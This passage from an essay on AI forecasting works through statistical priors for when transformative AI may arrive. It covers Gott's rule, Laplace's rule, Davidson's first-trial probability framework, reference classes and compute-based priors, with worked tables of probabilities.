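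### An unknown but constant hazard rate

A second route to a heavy-tailed prior begins with a simple model of arrival. Suppose the hazard rate is constant, but nobody knows how high it is. If the rate were λ a year, the probability of no arrival within t years would be e^(−λt). The forecaster spreads belief over possible rates with a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)

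The next step is to average e^(−λt) over these rates. Multiplying the density by e^(−λt) simply replaces b with b + t in the exponent, and the total changes from a multiple of 1/b^a to the same multiple of 1/(b + t)^a. The ratio of the two totals is the probability of a longer wait than t:

P(arrival later than t) = (b/(b + t))^a

This is a Pareto-type prior, whose tail falls as a power of the waiting time, far more slowly than an exponential. The expected hazard rate at the start is *a*/*b*, as if we had already seen *a* arrivals in *b* years of observation. After *s* real years without an arrival, *b* grows to *b* + *s* and *a* stays the same. *The Lindy Effect*, a blog post on why long-lived things tend to last, sets out the same model for lifetimes.

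The priors in the next table all have an expected hazard rate of 1 in 70 per year. The prior in the last row includes no uncertainty about the rate.

| a | b | Near-term probability | Median wait | Probability of a wait over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35 years | 11.8% | 105 years | 18% |
| 1 | 70 years | 12.5% | 70 years | 6.5% |
| 2 | 140 years | 12.9% | 58 years | 1.5% |
| Rate known exactly | | 13.3% | 49 years | Under 0.0001% |

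The near-term probability barely changes from row to row because it depends mostly on the expected hazard rate. Uncertainty about the rate mainly affects the tail. A forecaster who is certain the rate is 1 in 70 is almost sure that arrival will take less than a thousand years, while one who has the same expected rate but is uncertain about it may assign an 18% probability to a wait of over a thousand years.

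Ord (2023) showed how general this result is in the paper *The Lindy Effect*. The Lindy effect is the tendency of things with longer pasts to have longer futures. Ord showed that it arises even when the true hazard rate is constant or rising, as long as one is uncertain how high the rate is, because a long past is evidence for a low rate. The effect therefore doesn't require things to become more robust with age, although people often assume it does.

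In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) used a Pareto distribution to predict when people will gain a clear idea of how much more progress AGI requires, not when AGI will arrive. They compare this to predicting when an aircraft will start to taxi to the runway rather than when it will take off.

They give three arguments for the Pareto shape. The first uses dimensional analysis and resembles the reasoning about units above. The second uses an unknown constant hazard rate and Laplace's rule. The third uses stable distributions, which keep their shape when one adds independent draws from them. All of these except the normal distribution have Pareto-like tails, so they are natural candidates for a wait made up of many separate delays, some possibly enormous. The third argument is weaker than the other two, since many moderate delays would add up to something close to a normal distribution.

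According to *New Paper* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, people should therefore put much more emphasis on short-term strategies than they would under a less skewed distribution with the same median. In an invented example with a median of 30 years, a Pareto-type prior with a = 1 and b = 30 gives 25% to the first ten years and 23% to waits of over a century. A normal distribution with the same median and a standard deviation of ten years gives about 2% to the first ten years and practically nothing to the longer waits.

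The result doesn't carry over directly to transformative AI, which may come long after the taxiing starts. A forecaster would have to add a second distribution for that delay, which would lower the near-term probability. The taxiing may not have started even now, since well-informed people still disagree so much about timelines. Transformative AI might also arrive without any earlier moment of clarity, in which case the start of taxiing would not be a useful guide to when it arrives.

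### Gott's rule

If b shrinks to zero and a is 1, the Pareto-type prior has no time scale of its own, so the forecast depends only on the wait so far. After s years without arrival, the probability of waiting at least another t years is s/(s + t). If we count the wait for transformative AI from 1956, s is 70, so the probability of arrival in the next ten years is 10/80, or 12.5%. The median further wait is another 70 years, and the central 95% interval runs from 1.8 to 2,730 years. Laplace's rule, with one trial a year, gives nearly the same ten-year probability, 12.3%.

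The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached this formula by a different argument in *Nature* (Gott 1993). He applied the Copernican principle, the idea that an observer is probably not in a special place, to time. He had thought of this while visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. If nothing was special about the date of his visit, there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's existence, in which case the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. The Wall came down 20 years later. By the same reasoning, he gave our species, at 200,000 years old, a 95% chance of lasting between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years more.

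The physicist Carlton Caves thought that such a universal rule had to be wrong. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), he accepted that a visitor who doesn't know the Wall's age is equally likely to be at any point in its history, but Gott did know its age. Someone who knows how long a thing has lasted should take their prior over its total duration, rule out the durations that are now too short, and rescale the rest. The Copernican principle plays no part in this step, so for a given age the forecast depends only on the prior.

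Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, identified the prior that produces Gott's rule. Its density is proportional to 1/T², where T is the total duration, which is the Pareto-type density with a = 1 as b approaches zero. Gott had accepted a derivation from Jeffreys's density, 1/T, but Caves showed that it wrongly combined an assumption that holds only for things already in progress with a prior for all things, in progress or not. When 1/T is correctly combined with a known starting date, the tail is so heavy that any finite period still has a probability of zero. Getting a usable answer requires an upper bound, such as the 1,000-year bound that gives the 5% for AI.

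Caves found that 1/T² also has a special status, since it follows from Jeffreys's density if one applies that density to the durations of things one finds in progress instead of all such things. Both densities are free of any time scale. So are those for other values of a, which give the next ten years a probability of 6.5% if a is 0.5 and 23% if a is 2. Not knowing the time scale therefore implies that the prior should fall as some power of the wait, but not which power. MacAskill and Ord were left with much the same question about how fast a prior should decline.

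### Odd results for other waits

Gott's rule gives absurd answers for many familiar things. In one of Caves's examples, a woman celebrating her 50th birthday would have a 50% chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. In another, a captive knows that poison gas will fill the room 30 minutes after a timer starts. The captive wakes to see that the timer has run for 20 minutes, and the rule gives a two-thirds chance that at least ten more remain.

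Caves also proposed a bet. In 1999 he listed 24 dogs belonging to colleagues and students and picked the six that were over ten years old. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not reach twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of doing so. Gott declined, saying his rule applied to a dog picked at random from the whole list. By 2008 all six had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

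The objection matters more for long-awaited events, because they resemble the wait for AI. In 1996, when the Chicago White Sox had not won baseball's World Series since 1917, Gott predicted with 95% confidence that they would next win between 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005. Gott's rule had given them about a 10% chance of winning by then, while giving every club the same chance each year would have yielded 26%. The Chicago Cubs, who had last won in 1908, won again in 2016. In 2008, the rule had given them a 50% chance of going at least another 99 years without a title, while equal chances for 30 clubs would have yielded 3.5%.

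In reply, Gott reported in *Space Longevity* that his 95% intervals had been right for 94.55% of the 313 world leaders in power on the day his *Nature* article appeared, with one case still undecided. This is a good result, but it tests the rule on a group of people at different stages of their careers. Caves agrees that the rule works for such groups but argues that it fails for a particular leader or dog whose age one already knows. The forecast for AI is of this kind, because there is only one case and we know its age.

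A better defence is to restrict the rule to cases where one knows almost nothing except the age. Caves himself calls it the best bet when a person can't identify any time scale, and Ord considers the Lindy estimate a good starting point when information is scarce. In the absurd examples, people know much more than the age, such as that humans rarely live past 100 and that a baseball club replaces its players and managers within a few years.

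The equivalent for AI is less clear. Transformative AI has never arrived before, so there is no typical wait to use, but other ambitious technologies have taken decades, and research careers and computer generations have known lengths. A forecaster who accepts any of these as relevant has a reason to depart from 12.5%. Caves thinks that following a phenomenon as it develops usually improves a prediction more than refining the prior does.

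### Whether people ask mostly near the end

Gott's argument assumes that we ask at a random point in the wait. But people may be much more likely to ask about AI's arrival when it is close. A reader of the spaceflight blog Centauri Dreams (2012) made a similar objection to Gott's predictions about space travel, noting that the chance of someone asking where we are in the history of spaceflight depends on the answer.

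Suppose the number of people asking when transformative AI will arrive grows by 5% a year until it arrives. Then about 39% of everyone who ever asks will do so in the last ten years of the wait, however long the wait is. If the number stayed constant over a 140-year wait, only 7% would ask in the last ten years. By this argument, people asking now should expect to be nearer the end of the wait than Gott's rule implies.

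The 39% can't serve directly as a near-term probability, for the reason Caves gave about the Wall. It applies to a person picked at random from everyone who asks, but people asking today know the date and don't know that interest will keep growing until arrival. They can, however, use the present level of interest as evidence. If they think this much interest is three times as probable when arrival is less than ten years away as when it isn't, Gott's 12.5% rises to 30%.

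A factor of three may be too high, because interest has been a poor guide before. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and funding for the field later collapsed more than once. Interest can also grow because a field has more money or better publicity. To the extent that interest reflects technical progress, it overlaps with evidence the forecaster will want to consider separately.

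### When the wait began

The 70 years in Gott's rule also depend on when we say the wait began. If it began in 2000, the chance of arrival in the next ten years is 10/36, or 28%. If it began in 2012, when neural networks began to outperform other methods at recognising images, the chance is 42%. If it began with our species at least 50,000 years ago, the chance is at most 0.02%.

The very early start is the easiest to reject. The model behind the rule has a constant hazard rate, so anyone who counts from the Stone Age assumes that AI was as likely to arrive in a typical year then as it is now. The same criticism applies less strongly to 1956, when only a handful of people worked on AI. If the hazard rate has risen with research effort, the early years without success are weaker evidence of a long wait than the rule assumes, and 12.5% is too low.

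The choice of starting date matters less once b is well above zero. With a = 1 and b = 100 years, the near-term probability is 5.6% for a start in 1956, 7.4% for 2000 and 8.1% for 2012. Davidson found the same pattern when he assumed a 1% chance of success in the first year, which corresponds to roughly these values of a and b. When he moved the start from 1956 to 2000, his probability at the end of 2020 that AGI would arrive by the end of 2036 rose only from 9% to 12%. Gott's rule is so sensitive to the starting date because, with b at zero, it uses only the number of years since that date.

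A forecaster who sets b at 100 years can no longer claim to know nothing about the time scale. With a = 1, this choice implies that the chance of success was about 1% in the first year of trying. Someone who thinks it was 0.1% would set b at 1,000 years. Counting from 1956, their near-term probability would then be 0.9% instead of 5.6%.

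## Setting the annual chance from past research efforts

The difference between 5.6% and 0.9% came from the assumed chance that AI research would succeed in its first year. Davidson tried to estimate that chance from how long other ambitious research efforts took. His method corrects a much older rule, which ignores the history of research.

### Laplace's rule applied to AI

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and assumed that before the first day every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely. To apply this to AI, we can treat each year of research as a trial that succeeds if someone builds AGI that year.

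For a given p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. By Bayes' rule, the density of p after n failures is proportional to the same expression, so high values of p soon lose almost all their weight. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the average of p under this new distribution:

∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The first equals 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) and the second equals 1/(n + 1), so dividing the first by the second gives 1/(n + 2). We get the same answer if we imagine one success and one failure before the first real trial, then take the share of successes among all trials, real and imagined.

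Davidson counted 64 failed years from the Dartmouth meeting of 1956 to the end of 2020, so the rule gave 2021 a chance of 1/66. If 2021 failed too, the chance for 2022 would be 1/67, and so on. The probability that all sixteen years up to 2036 fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

or 80%. That leaves 20% for AGI by the end of 2036.

The rule gives implausibly high probabilities when applied at the start. With no failures yet, 1/(n + 2) is 1/2, so someone using it at Dartmouth would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance (1 − 1/11) within ten. Another standard prior for an unknown chance, also due to Jeffreys, puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1, but it still gives 50% for the first year and 82% for the first ten.

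The early optimism still matters, even though the first ten years are long over, because it raises later forecasts too. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will come next year is that it hasn't come so far. But people in 1956 already had another reason for doubt, because very ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Taking that into account lowers the chance for the first year and for every year after it.

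The early figures also change with the length of a trial. The chance of AGI in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones, and nothing about AI research makes a year the right unit. The forecast for 2036 hardly changes (19.5% with two-year trials, 20.0% with monthly ones), because 64 years of failure outweigh two imagined trials of almost any reasonable length. The rule goes wrong early on because it gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, however long the trial is.

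Jaime Sevilla and Ege Erdil have proposed a time-invariant version of Laplace's rule to remove this dependence on trial length. Their version makes the trials ever shorter and counts only the time that has passed. For an event that has not yet happened, it gives the same forecast as Gott's rule, 12.5% for the ten years after 2026. The early optimism remains, since one year after Dartmouth the formula would have given AGI a 90% chance of arriving within the next nine years.

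### Lowering the starting chance

Davidson keeps the assumption that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, but lets the forecaster choose four inputs that Laplace's rule fixes implicitly: when to start counting failures, what counts as a trial, how likely the first trial is to succeed, and how firmly to hold that estimate.

The absence of AGI before the start date should tell us little about the chances afterwards. Davidson mostly uses 1956 as the start date. He counts each calendar year of sustained research as one trial, though he also tries defining trials by research effort and computing power. The first-trial probability, written 1/N, is the chance of success we would have given the first year. The number of virtual successes, v, is how many successes we imagine having seen before the start.

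These inputs fit together in one formula. If v imagined successes make up a share 1/N of the imagined trials, there must be vN imagined trials in all. After n real failures there are still v successes, now among vN + n trials, so the chance that the next trial succeeds is

v/(vN + n) = 1/(N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* = 2 and *v* = 1. The formula is also the year-by-year counterpart of the gamma model that leads to Pareto-type priors, with *a* = *v* and *b* ≈ *vN*.

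When v is 1, the yearly chances multiply out neatly. After n failures, the probability of success within the next t years is

t/(N + n + t − 1)

Before any research, when n is zero, this reaches 50% after N − 1 years. Someone who gives the first year a 1/300 chance therefore expects a median wait of 299 years.

The lower the first-trial probability, the less the failures lower it. Davidson imagines a traveller who arrives in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. If they first thought the daily chance of rain was 1/2, they should now put it at 1/12. If they first put it at 1/50, ten dry days are what they expected, so they should lower it only to 1/60.

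The number of virtual successes also affects how much failures lower the estimated annual chance of success. The table starts from a first-trial probability of 1/100 and shows the chance of success in the next year after long runs of failure.

| Virtual successes | After 50 failed years | After 100 failed years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1,100 |
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 |
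| 2 | 1/125 | 1/150 |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 |

Davidson thinks the estimate in the first row falls too much after failures. If the yearly chance really is 1/100, fifty failures in a row are more likely than not, so they shouldn't cut the estimate to a sixth of its starting value. He thinks the estimate in the last row falls too little, because a hundred failures in a row would have had only a 37% probability at that rate and should lower the estimate further than 1/110. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1, and mostly uses 1.

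A principle supports these judgements about which updates look sensible, and Davidson credits it to Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed his report. If AGI clearly belonged to one reference class, and everything in that class had proved about equally hard, a forecaster could be confident about AGI's difficulty and use many virtual successes. But AGI loosely resembles several classes whose members vary a great deal in difficulty, which is a reason to use few. The number of virtual successes matters little when the first-trial probability is low. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the probability of AGI by 2036, judged at the end of 2020, is 3.6% with half a virtual success, 4.2% with one and 5.1% with ten. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the figures are 6.4%, 8.9% and 14%.

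Letting the forecaster set the first-trial probability also solves the problem of trial length, as long as they derive it from the chance of success over a period of time. Suppose they think the first twenty years had a 10% chance of success. N is 181 with yearly trials and 2,161 with monthly trials. Either way, the chance of success in the first ten years is 5.3%, and the forecast for 2036 is 6.2%.

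A disagreement about the start date can often be restated as one about the first-trial probability. Someone could start the count in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have tried to automate their work since the first societies. If every year since then counts as a full trial, the probability of AGI by 2036 is about 0.2%, even with a first-trial probability as high as 1/50. Davidson gives ancient years less weight than modern ones by scaling each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress (measured by the growth of French income per person). The nearly seven thousand years before 1956 then amount to only 139 to 220 modern ones. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, counting them lowers the 2036 forecast from 4.2% to about 3%.

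With one virtual success, the forecast depends only on the sum of N and n. A forecaster who starts at 1/100 in 5000 BC and counts 139 failed trials up to 1956 will make the same forecasts from then on as one who starts at 1/239 in 1956. The two may date the start of the attempt differently, as long as they agree on a trial's chance of success at the time of the Dartmouth workshop.

### Four reference classes

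Too few great projects succeeded in their first year to estimate a first-trial probability directly. Epoch AI explains that one can instead estimate the chance of success after many years and work backwards. For example, with one virtual success, a 25% chance of success within 100 years requires N to be about 300.

Davidson draws on four reference classes. The one he considers most informative is ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific or engineering field is explicitly trying to build. He lists eleven such advances from the past, with a median completion time of 75 years. He argues that it would be odd to give a well-funded field almost no chance of achieving one of its central aims within a century. If the chance of success within 100 years is at least 3%, the first-trial probability must be above about 1/3,000. His conservative estimate is 1/300, based on a 25% chance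 of success within 100 years, and his optimistic estimate is 1/50, based on a 50% chance within 50 years.

The eleven advances are all successes, which biases the class towards optimism. A median of 75 years alone would imply a first-trial probability of about 1/76, whereas the conservative estimate of 1/300 implies a median of 299 years. The lower probability has to account for both failed projects and the possibility that AGI is harder than anything on the list. Davidson made this adjustment by judgement because he had no count of the failures.

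Davidson's next reference class is the transformative technologies, including AGI, that researchers were trying to build in 2020. He uses it to check the whole method. If the same reasoning implied that several of these technologies should arrive within a decade, something would be wrong. Suppose there are ten, each with 64 years of failed attempts, like AGI. A first-trial probability of 1/100 implies about 0.6 arrivals among them over the next ten years, and 1/300 implies about 0.3. Davidson expects fewer than 0.5, or fewer than 0.25 on a stricter view, and derives upper bounds on the first-trial probability of 1/100 and 1/300 respectively. He thinks the comparison is highly relevant in principle but puts very little trust in the numbers, partly because nobody has a proper list of such technologies.

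Past developments that transformed work and society give another upper bound on the annual chance of AGI, because AGI can't be more likely in a given year than a transformative development of any kind. Many people doubt AGI because its effects would be so large, and this bound quantifies that doubt. If history contains two transformative developments, and their yearly chance rises and falls with the pace of technological progress, the first-trial probability should be below 1/130. The obvious weakness is the count of two, since Davidson concedes that there may be no past development with an impact comparable to AGI's. He rates this class only somewhat informative.

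The best data come from mathematical conjectures, the class he trusts least. The research group AI Impacts studied how long notable conjectures stay open, and found that an unsolved one has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. Conjectures have clear dates of statement and proof, and the group did not select them for difficulty. But proving a theorem is probably not much like building AGI.

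Davidson settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 without using a formula to combine these. He favours the upper part of the range, and his central value is 1/300. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says that someone could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. The classes are more useful for ruling out extreme values than for choosing a central one. He thinks it would be difficult to justify a value below 1/3,000 or above 1/50, but only the first class points to 1/300, and that depends on his conservative reading of it.

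### From the starting chance to a forecast

The next table applies the formula with one virtual success and a start in 1956. Its last two columns give the probability of AGI by the end of 2036, the first calculated after 64 years without AGI and the second after 70, at the end of 2026.

| First-trial probability | Within the first 100 years of research | By 2036, judged at the end of 2020 | By 2036, judged at the end of 2026 |
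|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 99% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 9.1% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3,000 | 3.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The central value therefore gives a near-term probability of about 2.6%, and Davidson's preferred range gives 0.9% to 5.6%. The figures in the last column are lower than those beside them mainly because they cover ten years instead of sixteen.

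All of these figures leave out evidence about current AI systems. In 2021, Davidson judged that AI systems were still far from AGI, and including that judgement would have lowered his near-term figures. A forecaster in 2026 has to reassess how far current systems are from AGI.

The table also shows that seventy years of failure rule out a high near-term probability, at least with one virtual success and a start in 1956. Even a first-trial probability close to 1 gives only 10/80 for the next ten years, the same 12.5% as Gott's rule. But those seventy years do almost nothing to justify a very low probability, since they reduce a yearly chance of 1/300 to 1/370, and one of 1/1,000 only to 1/1,070. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below 1% and cites decades of failure as the reason must either have thought the project nearly hopeless before it began or be relying on other evidence.

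### In defence of Laplace's figure

One might reply that Laplace's rule gives implausible results only for the 1950s, and that 12% for the next decade is not extreme. Some people in the 1950s were also optimistic about AI. The organisers of the Dartmouth meeting hoped that a small group could make a significant advance on some of its problems in a single summer.

However, a significant advance is much less than AGI, and the years since then without AGI are strong evidence against Laplace's rule. Under that rule, the probability of no AGI by the end of 2026 was 1/71, or 1.4%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, it was 81%. The absence of AGI so far therefore favours the lower starting chance by a Bayes factor of about 58. A forecaster who gave both equal credence in 1956 would now give Laplace's rule less than 2%.

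This doesn't show that 12% is too high. The near-term probability is also about 12% with a first-trial probability of 1/50 and trials counted from 2000, when Davidson estimates that computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. Those inputs are optimistic, but they are easier to defend than an even chance of AGI in 1957.

### Inventions that cannot succeed at first

A more serious objection is that the chance of success is often not constant, because early attempts at an invention can fail for lack of something essential. Nobody could have built a powered aeroplane in 1500, when there were no engines. If a forecaster had counted from 1500 with a first-trial probability of 1/300, four centuries of failure would have brought the yearly chance down to about 1/700 by 1903, when the Wright brothers flew. Failures from before light engines existed are weak evidence of how hard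 flight is with them, but the model counts them all as evidence.

For AI, the objection is clearly right about the first few years. AGI was more likely to arrive in 1970 than in 1957, but the basic model makes 1957 the most likely year. A forecaster can start the count later, say in 1966, but then the chance jumps immediately from zero to its highest value.

Davidson's better answer is to divide AGI into parts. Many definitions require several abilities, such as vision, language, planning and social skill, so AGI arrives only when the last of them does. In his conjunctive model, each part has its own first-trial probability and unknown chance of success. The parts are independent, so the probability that AGI has arrived by a given year is the product of the probabilities that each part has.

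Suppose there are two parts, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100. Each has about a 50% chance of completion within a century, so the chance of completing both is about 25%, the same as in the basic model at 1/300. In the first year, the chance of completing both is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 300. The yearly chance then climbs, overtakes the basic model's after a few decades, and later declines slowly. By 2020 it is slightly higher than the basic model's. Davidson gets a 5.4% chance by 2036 with two parts and 6.9% with a hundred, compared with 4.2% in the basic model. For the ten years after 2026, the chance is 3.4% with two parts and 2.6% in the basic model.

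Extra requirements raise the forecast because the comparison holds the chance of success in the first century fixed at 25%. If less of that probability falls in the early years, more must fall later. Someone who thinks the need for many parts makes AGI harder overall should also lower the 25%, and their forecast for 2036 could then fall. Davidson had already allowed for this when he chose 1/300, so he left the 25% unchanged. The probability by 2036 can become very low if one instead fixes a small chance of success over the first 500 years and requires a hundred independent parts. He thinks this view deserves some weight but that nobody should be confident in it.

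He also simulated a sequential model, in which each step must be complete before the next can begin. The yearly chance stays low for longer than in the basic model, then rises further. With ten steps, it takes about fifty years to overtake the basic model's chance, and the two then stay within a factor of about two.

### How many parts remain

The models agree so closely because they use only the fact that AGI doesn't exist yet. They contain no estimate of how many parts are finished, so for all they assume, a single one may be left. Someone who claims to know that several are left gets a very different answer. Davidson gives each remaining part Laplace's generous first-trial probability of 1/2 and 64 years of failure, and finds the following:

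| Parts known to remain at the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 14% |

This apparently powerful argument for scepticism assumes that the parts are independent, so success on one carries no information about the rest. The table would be the same if there had been a thousand parts at the start and researchers had completed 997 of them. Most people would take those 997 successes as a sign that the other three are within reach, but the independence assumption rules out that inference.

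The economics paper *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) relaxes this assumption in a model of how people's savings respond to the prospect of AI that both speeds up growth and replaces human labour. In this model, transformative AI needs an uncertain number of breakthroughs. Each month is a trial that may produce one, and the chance of success follows a beta distribution, as in Davidson's model. The waiting time then has a negative beta-binomial distribution. In the standard form of this distribution, a single unknown chance applies to every breakthrough, so success with the first is a reason to expect the next one sooner. If only one breakthrough is necessary, the model reduces to Davidson's.

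Suppose again that two breakthroughs are necessary and that the first-trial probability is 1/100 a year. The distribution of arrival dates is then almost the same whether the breakthroughs share one annual chance or have independent ones, with a 3.4% probability for the ten years after 2026. But if a forecaster learns that exactly one of the two happened in the first seventy years, the probability for those ten years becomes 5.6% with independent chances and 10.9% with a shared one. If neither has happened, it is about 0.3% in both cases. Most of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics who accept this kind of model could therefore be about how many breakthroughs remain, and this kind of prior excludes that evidence by design.

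Maresca doesn't use that evidence either. The households in the model only shift probability to later years as time passes without transformative AI, and Maresca leaves a version in which they count breakthroughs for future work. Maresca fits the distribution to published forecasts from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus, so the model doesn't provide an independent estimate of the annual chance. Maresca also moves any probability beyond sixty years to "never". The distribution is useful here because people can use it to express their own beliefs about the number and difficulty of the breakthroughs.

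Davidson gives a more general reply to the objection in an appendix and in his response to Hájek and Strasser's review. One can ignore trials and treat the formula simply as a distribution over how long AGI will take. He expects that another reasonable distribution would change the forecast for 2036 by less than a factor of two, if one kept the same view of how hard AGI looked at the start and how much the failures count. The conjunctive model fits this, and so does a constant annual chance that one knows exactly, which gives 5.2% instead of 4.2% at 1/300 and 15% instead of 8.9% at 1/100.

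The claim holds only if one excludes distributions with a last possible date. If someone in 1956 had spread their probability evenly over the next hundred years, each year would have received 1%. With no AGI by the end of 2020, 36 of those years would remain, and 16 of them fall by the end of 2036, so the forecast for AGI by then would be 16/36, or 44%. Davidson rejects such distributions for AGI because any last date would be arbitrary. He also admits that his argument is not conclusive, and he lists about a dozen other distributions that he did not investigate.

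### The choice of comparisons

One objection to these reference classes is that a forecaster can pick whichever ones suit them. Davidson published reviews of his report by Hájek and Strasser, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, with his replies. He says reviewers suggested quite different comparisons, including hard business problems, how long technologies take to go from conception to realisation, and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon.

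The ancient ambitions would probably lower the estimate a good deal, since most of them remain unfulfilled after thousands of years. But no serious scientific field worked on them for most of that time, and some may be impossible, whereas humans show that general intelligence can exist. The trip to the moon succeeded within a few decades of the first serious rocketry. How much the list should count against AGI depends on whether one thinks AGI is more like the moon landing or more like teleportation.

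A related worry is that the method would give respectable odds to anything people have long wanted, such as the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that alchemy would have different inputs: a much earlier start date, a lower first-trial probability, hardly any current researchers and a high initial probability of being impossible. This is a fair answer, but it shows how heavily the result depends on the inputs. A forecaster who already believes that AGI is like alchemy can choose inputs to match, and the formula provides no check on that choice.

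The choice of first-trial probability is subjective, but we can measure how much it matters. Tripling it from 1/300 gives a near-term probability of 5.6%, and dividing it by three gives 1.0%. This range is wide, but much narrower than the hundredfold difference between uniform priors with horizons of 100 and 10,000 years. A critic who changes the first-trial probability also has to defend the change with a claim about past research, for example that fewer than one in ten comparable projects succeed within a century. Historians could in principle check such a claim.

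Davidson suggests some such checks. One could list the ambitious technologies that people predicted between 1850 and 1920 and count how many were developed, or take what people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century and see how well the method would have forecast it. Such a test would also help with hindsight. Anyone who chooses a first-trial probability today knows that the first seventy years of AI research did not produce AGI. If that knowledge makes 1/300 feel more sensible than 1/50, applying the formula will count those years of failure twice.

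## Counting compute and research effort instead of years

Companies now spend billions of dollars on AI, but a rule that counts calendar years gives 2026 no more weight than 1956. If arrival depends on inputs such as research effort and computing power, a forecaster can instead put a prior over how much input transformative AI requires, and use the input's growth to convert amounts into dates. The probability of arrival between two dates is then the probability that the required amount lies between the totals the field has used by those dates. When an input grows fast, the field passes through more of the possible amounts each year, which raises the near-term probability even for a forecaster who has no opinion on whether transformative AI is close.

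### A prior over training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations.

Suppose a forecaster has a log-uniform prior over the number of operations that transformative AI will take, running from 10^27 to 10^42, a range of 15 orders of magnitude. If the field now stands at about 10^27, fivefold growth takes it through log₁₀ 5, or 0.70, orders of magnitude a year. The probability of arrival in the next year is therefore

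0.70 / 15 = 4.7%

If compute grew by only 0.1 orders of magnitude (26%) a year, the same beliefs about the required amount would give 0.1/15, or 0.7%. The table shows how other assumptions change the result.

| Operations required | Growth in compute | Arrival in the next year | Arrival in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 to 10^42 | Fivefold a year | 4.7% | 47% |
| 10^27 to 10^42 | 26% a year | 0.7% | 7% |
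| 10^27 to 10^37 | Fivefold a year | 7.0% | 70% |
| 10^27 to 10^52 | Fivefold a year | 2.8% | 28% |
| 10^30 to 10^42 | Fivefold a year | 0% | 33% |
| 10^27 to 10^42 | Fivefold for four years, then 1.4-fold | 4.7% | 25% |

Raising the upper bound from 10^42 to 10^52 lowers the near-term probability from 47% to 28%. Keeping the bound at 10^42 but setting aside 20% of the probability for larger amounts or for "never" gives 37%.

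A lower bound below the present level makes no difference. Someone who began with a range from 10^21 to 10^42 has since seen the first six orders of magnitude fail, and has the same 15 left. The prior therefore avoids the arbitrary starting date that a log-uniform prior over waiting time needs. But a lower bound above the present level matters a great deal. With a bound of 10^30, transformative AI can't arrive for a little over four years, and the probability is 5.8% a year after that. As with waiting times, choosing this bound means judging how close current systems are to transformative AI.

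The 47% also depends on compute growing fivefold a year for a decade, which is very hard to believe. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost $100 billion in less than four years and about $276 trillion in ten, more than the world produces in a year. If spending levelled off, compute could still grow about 1.4-fold a year because it keeps getting cheaper (fivefold growth in compute divided by 3.5-fold growth in cost). In the last row of the table, spending stops growing after four years, and the near-term probability falls to 25%.

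### Researcher-years

Davidson extends his calendar-year framework to inputs by changing what counts as a trial. For research effort, a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years devoted to AI so far. Using a single researcher-year as the trial has odd consequences when a field grows exponentially, because the number of trials per year also grows exponentially and the probability of success is concentrated around one period. Someone in 1956 would have had to consider AGI much more likely to arrive after fifty years of research than after thirty or seventy. Even after a thousand years of ever larger failed efforts, they would be as confident as they had ever been that AGI would arrive the following year.

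Davidson derives the 1% rule from a standard economic model of research by Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ describes how earlier progress affects later research. Davidson assumes that φ is below 1, because the number of researchers grew exponentially in the twentieth century while the growth rate of technology stayed roughly constant. Dividing both sides by A^φ and integrating over time shows that A^(1−φ) is proportional to R, the total researcher-years so far. A is therefore proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), so every 1% increase in R raises A by a fixed percentage, which is 2.01% if φ is 0.5.

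The last step is to assume that each 1% improvement in technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. This is a judgement, since the model would also allow giving the same chance to each equal absolute increase in A. Davidson rejects that alternative because it would spread his uncertainty over far fewer orders of magnitude, and because impressive breakthroughs don't seem to become more frequent with each successive 1% of progress.

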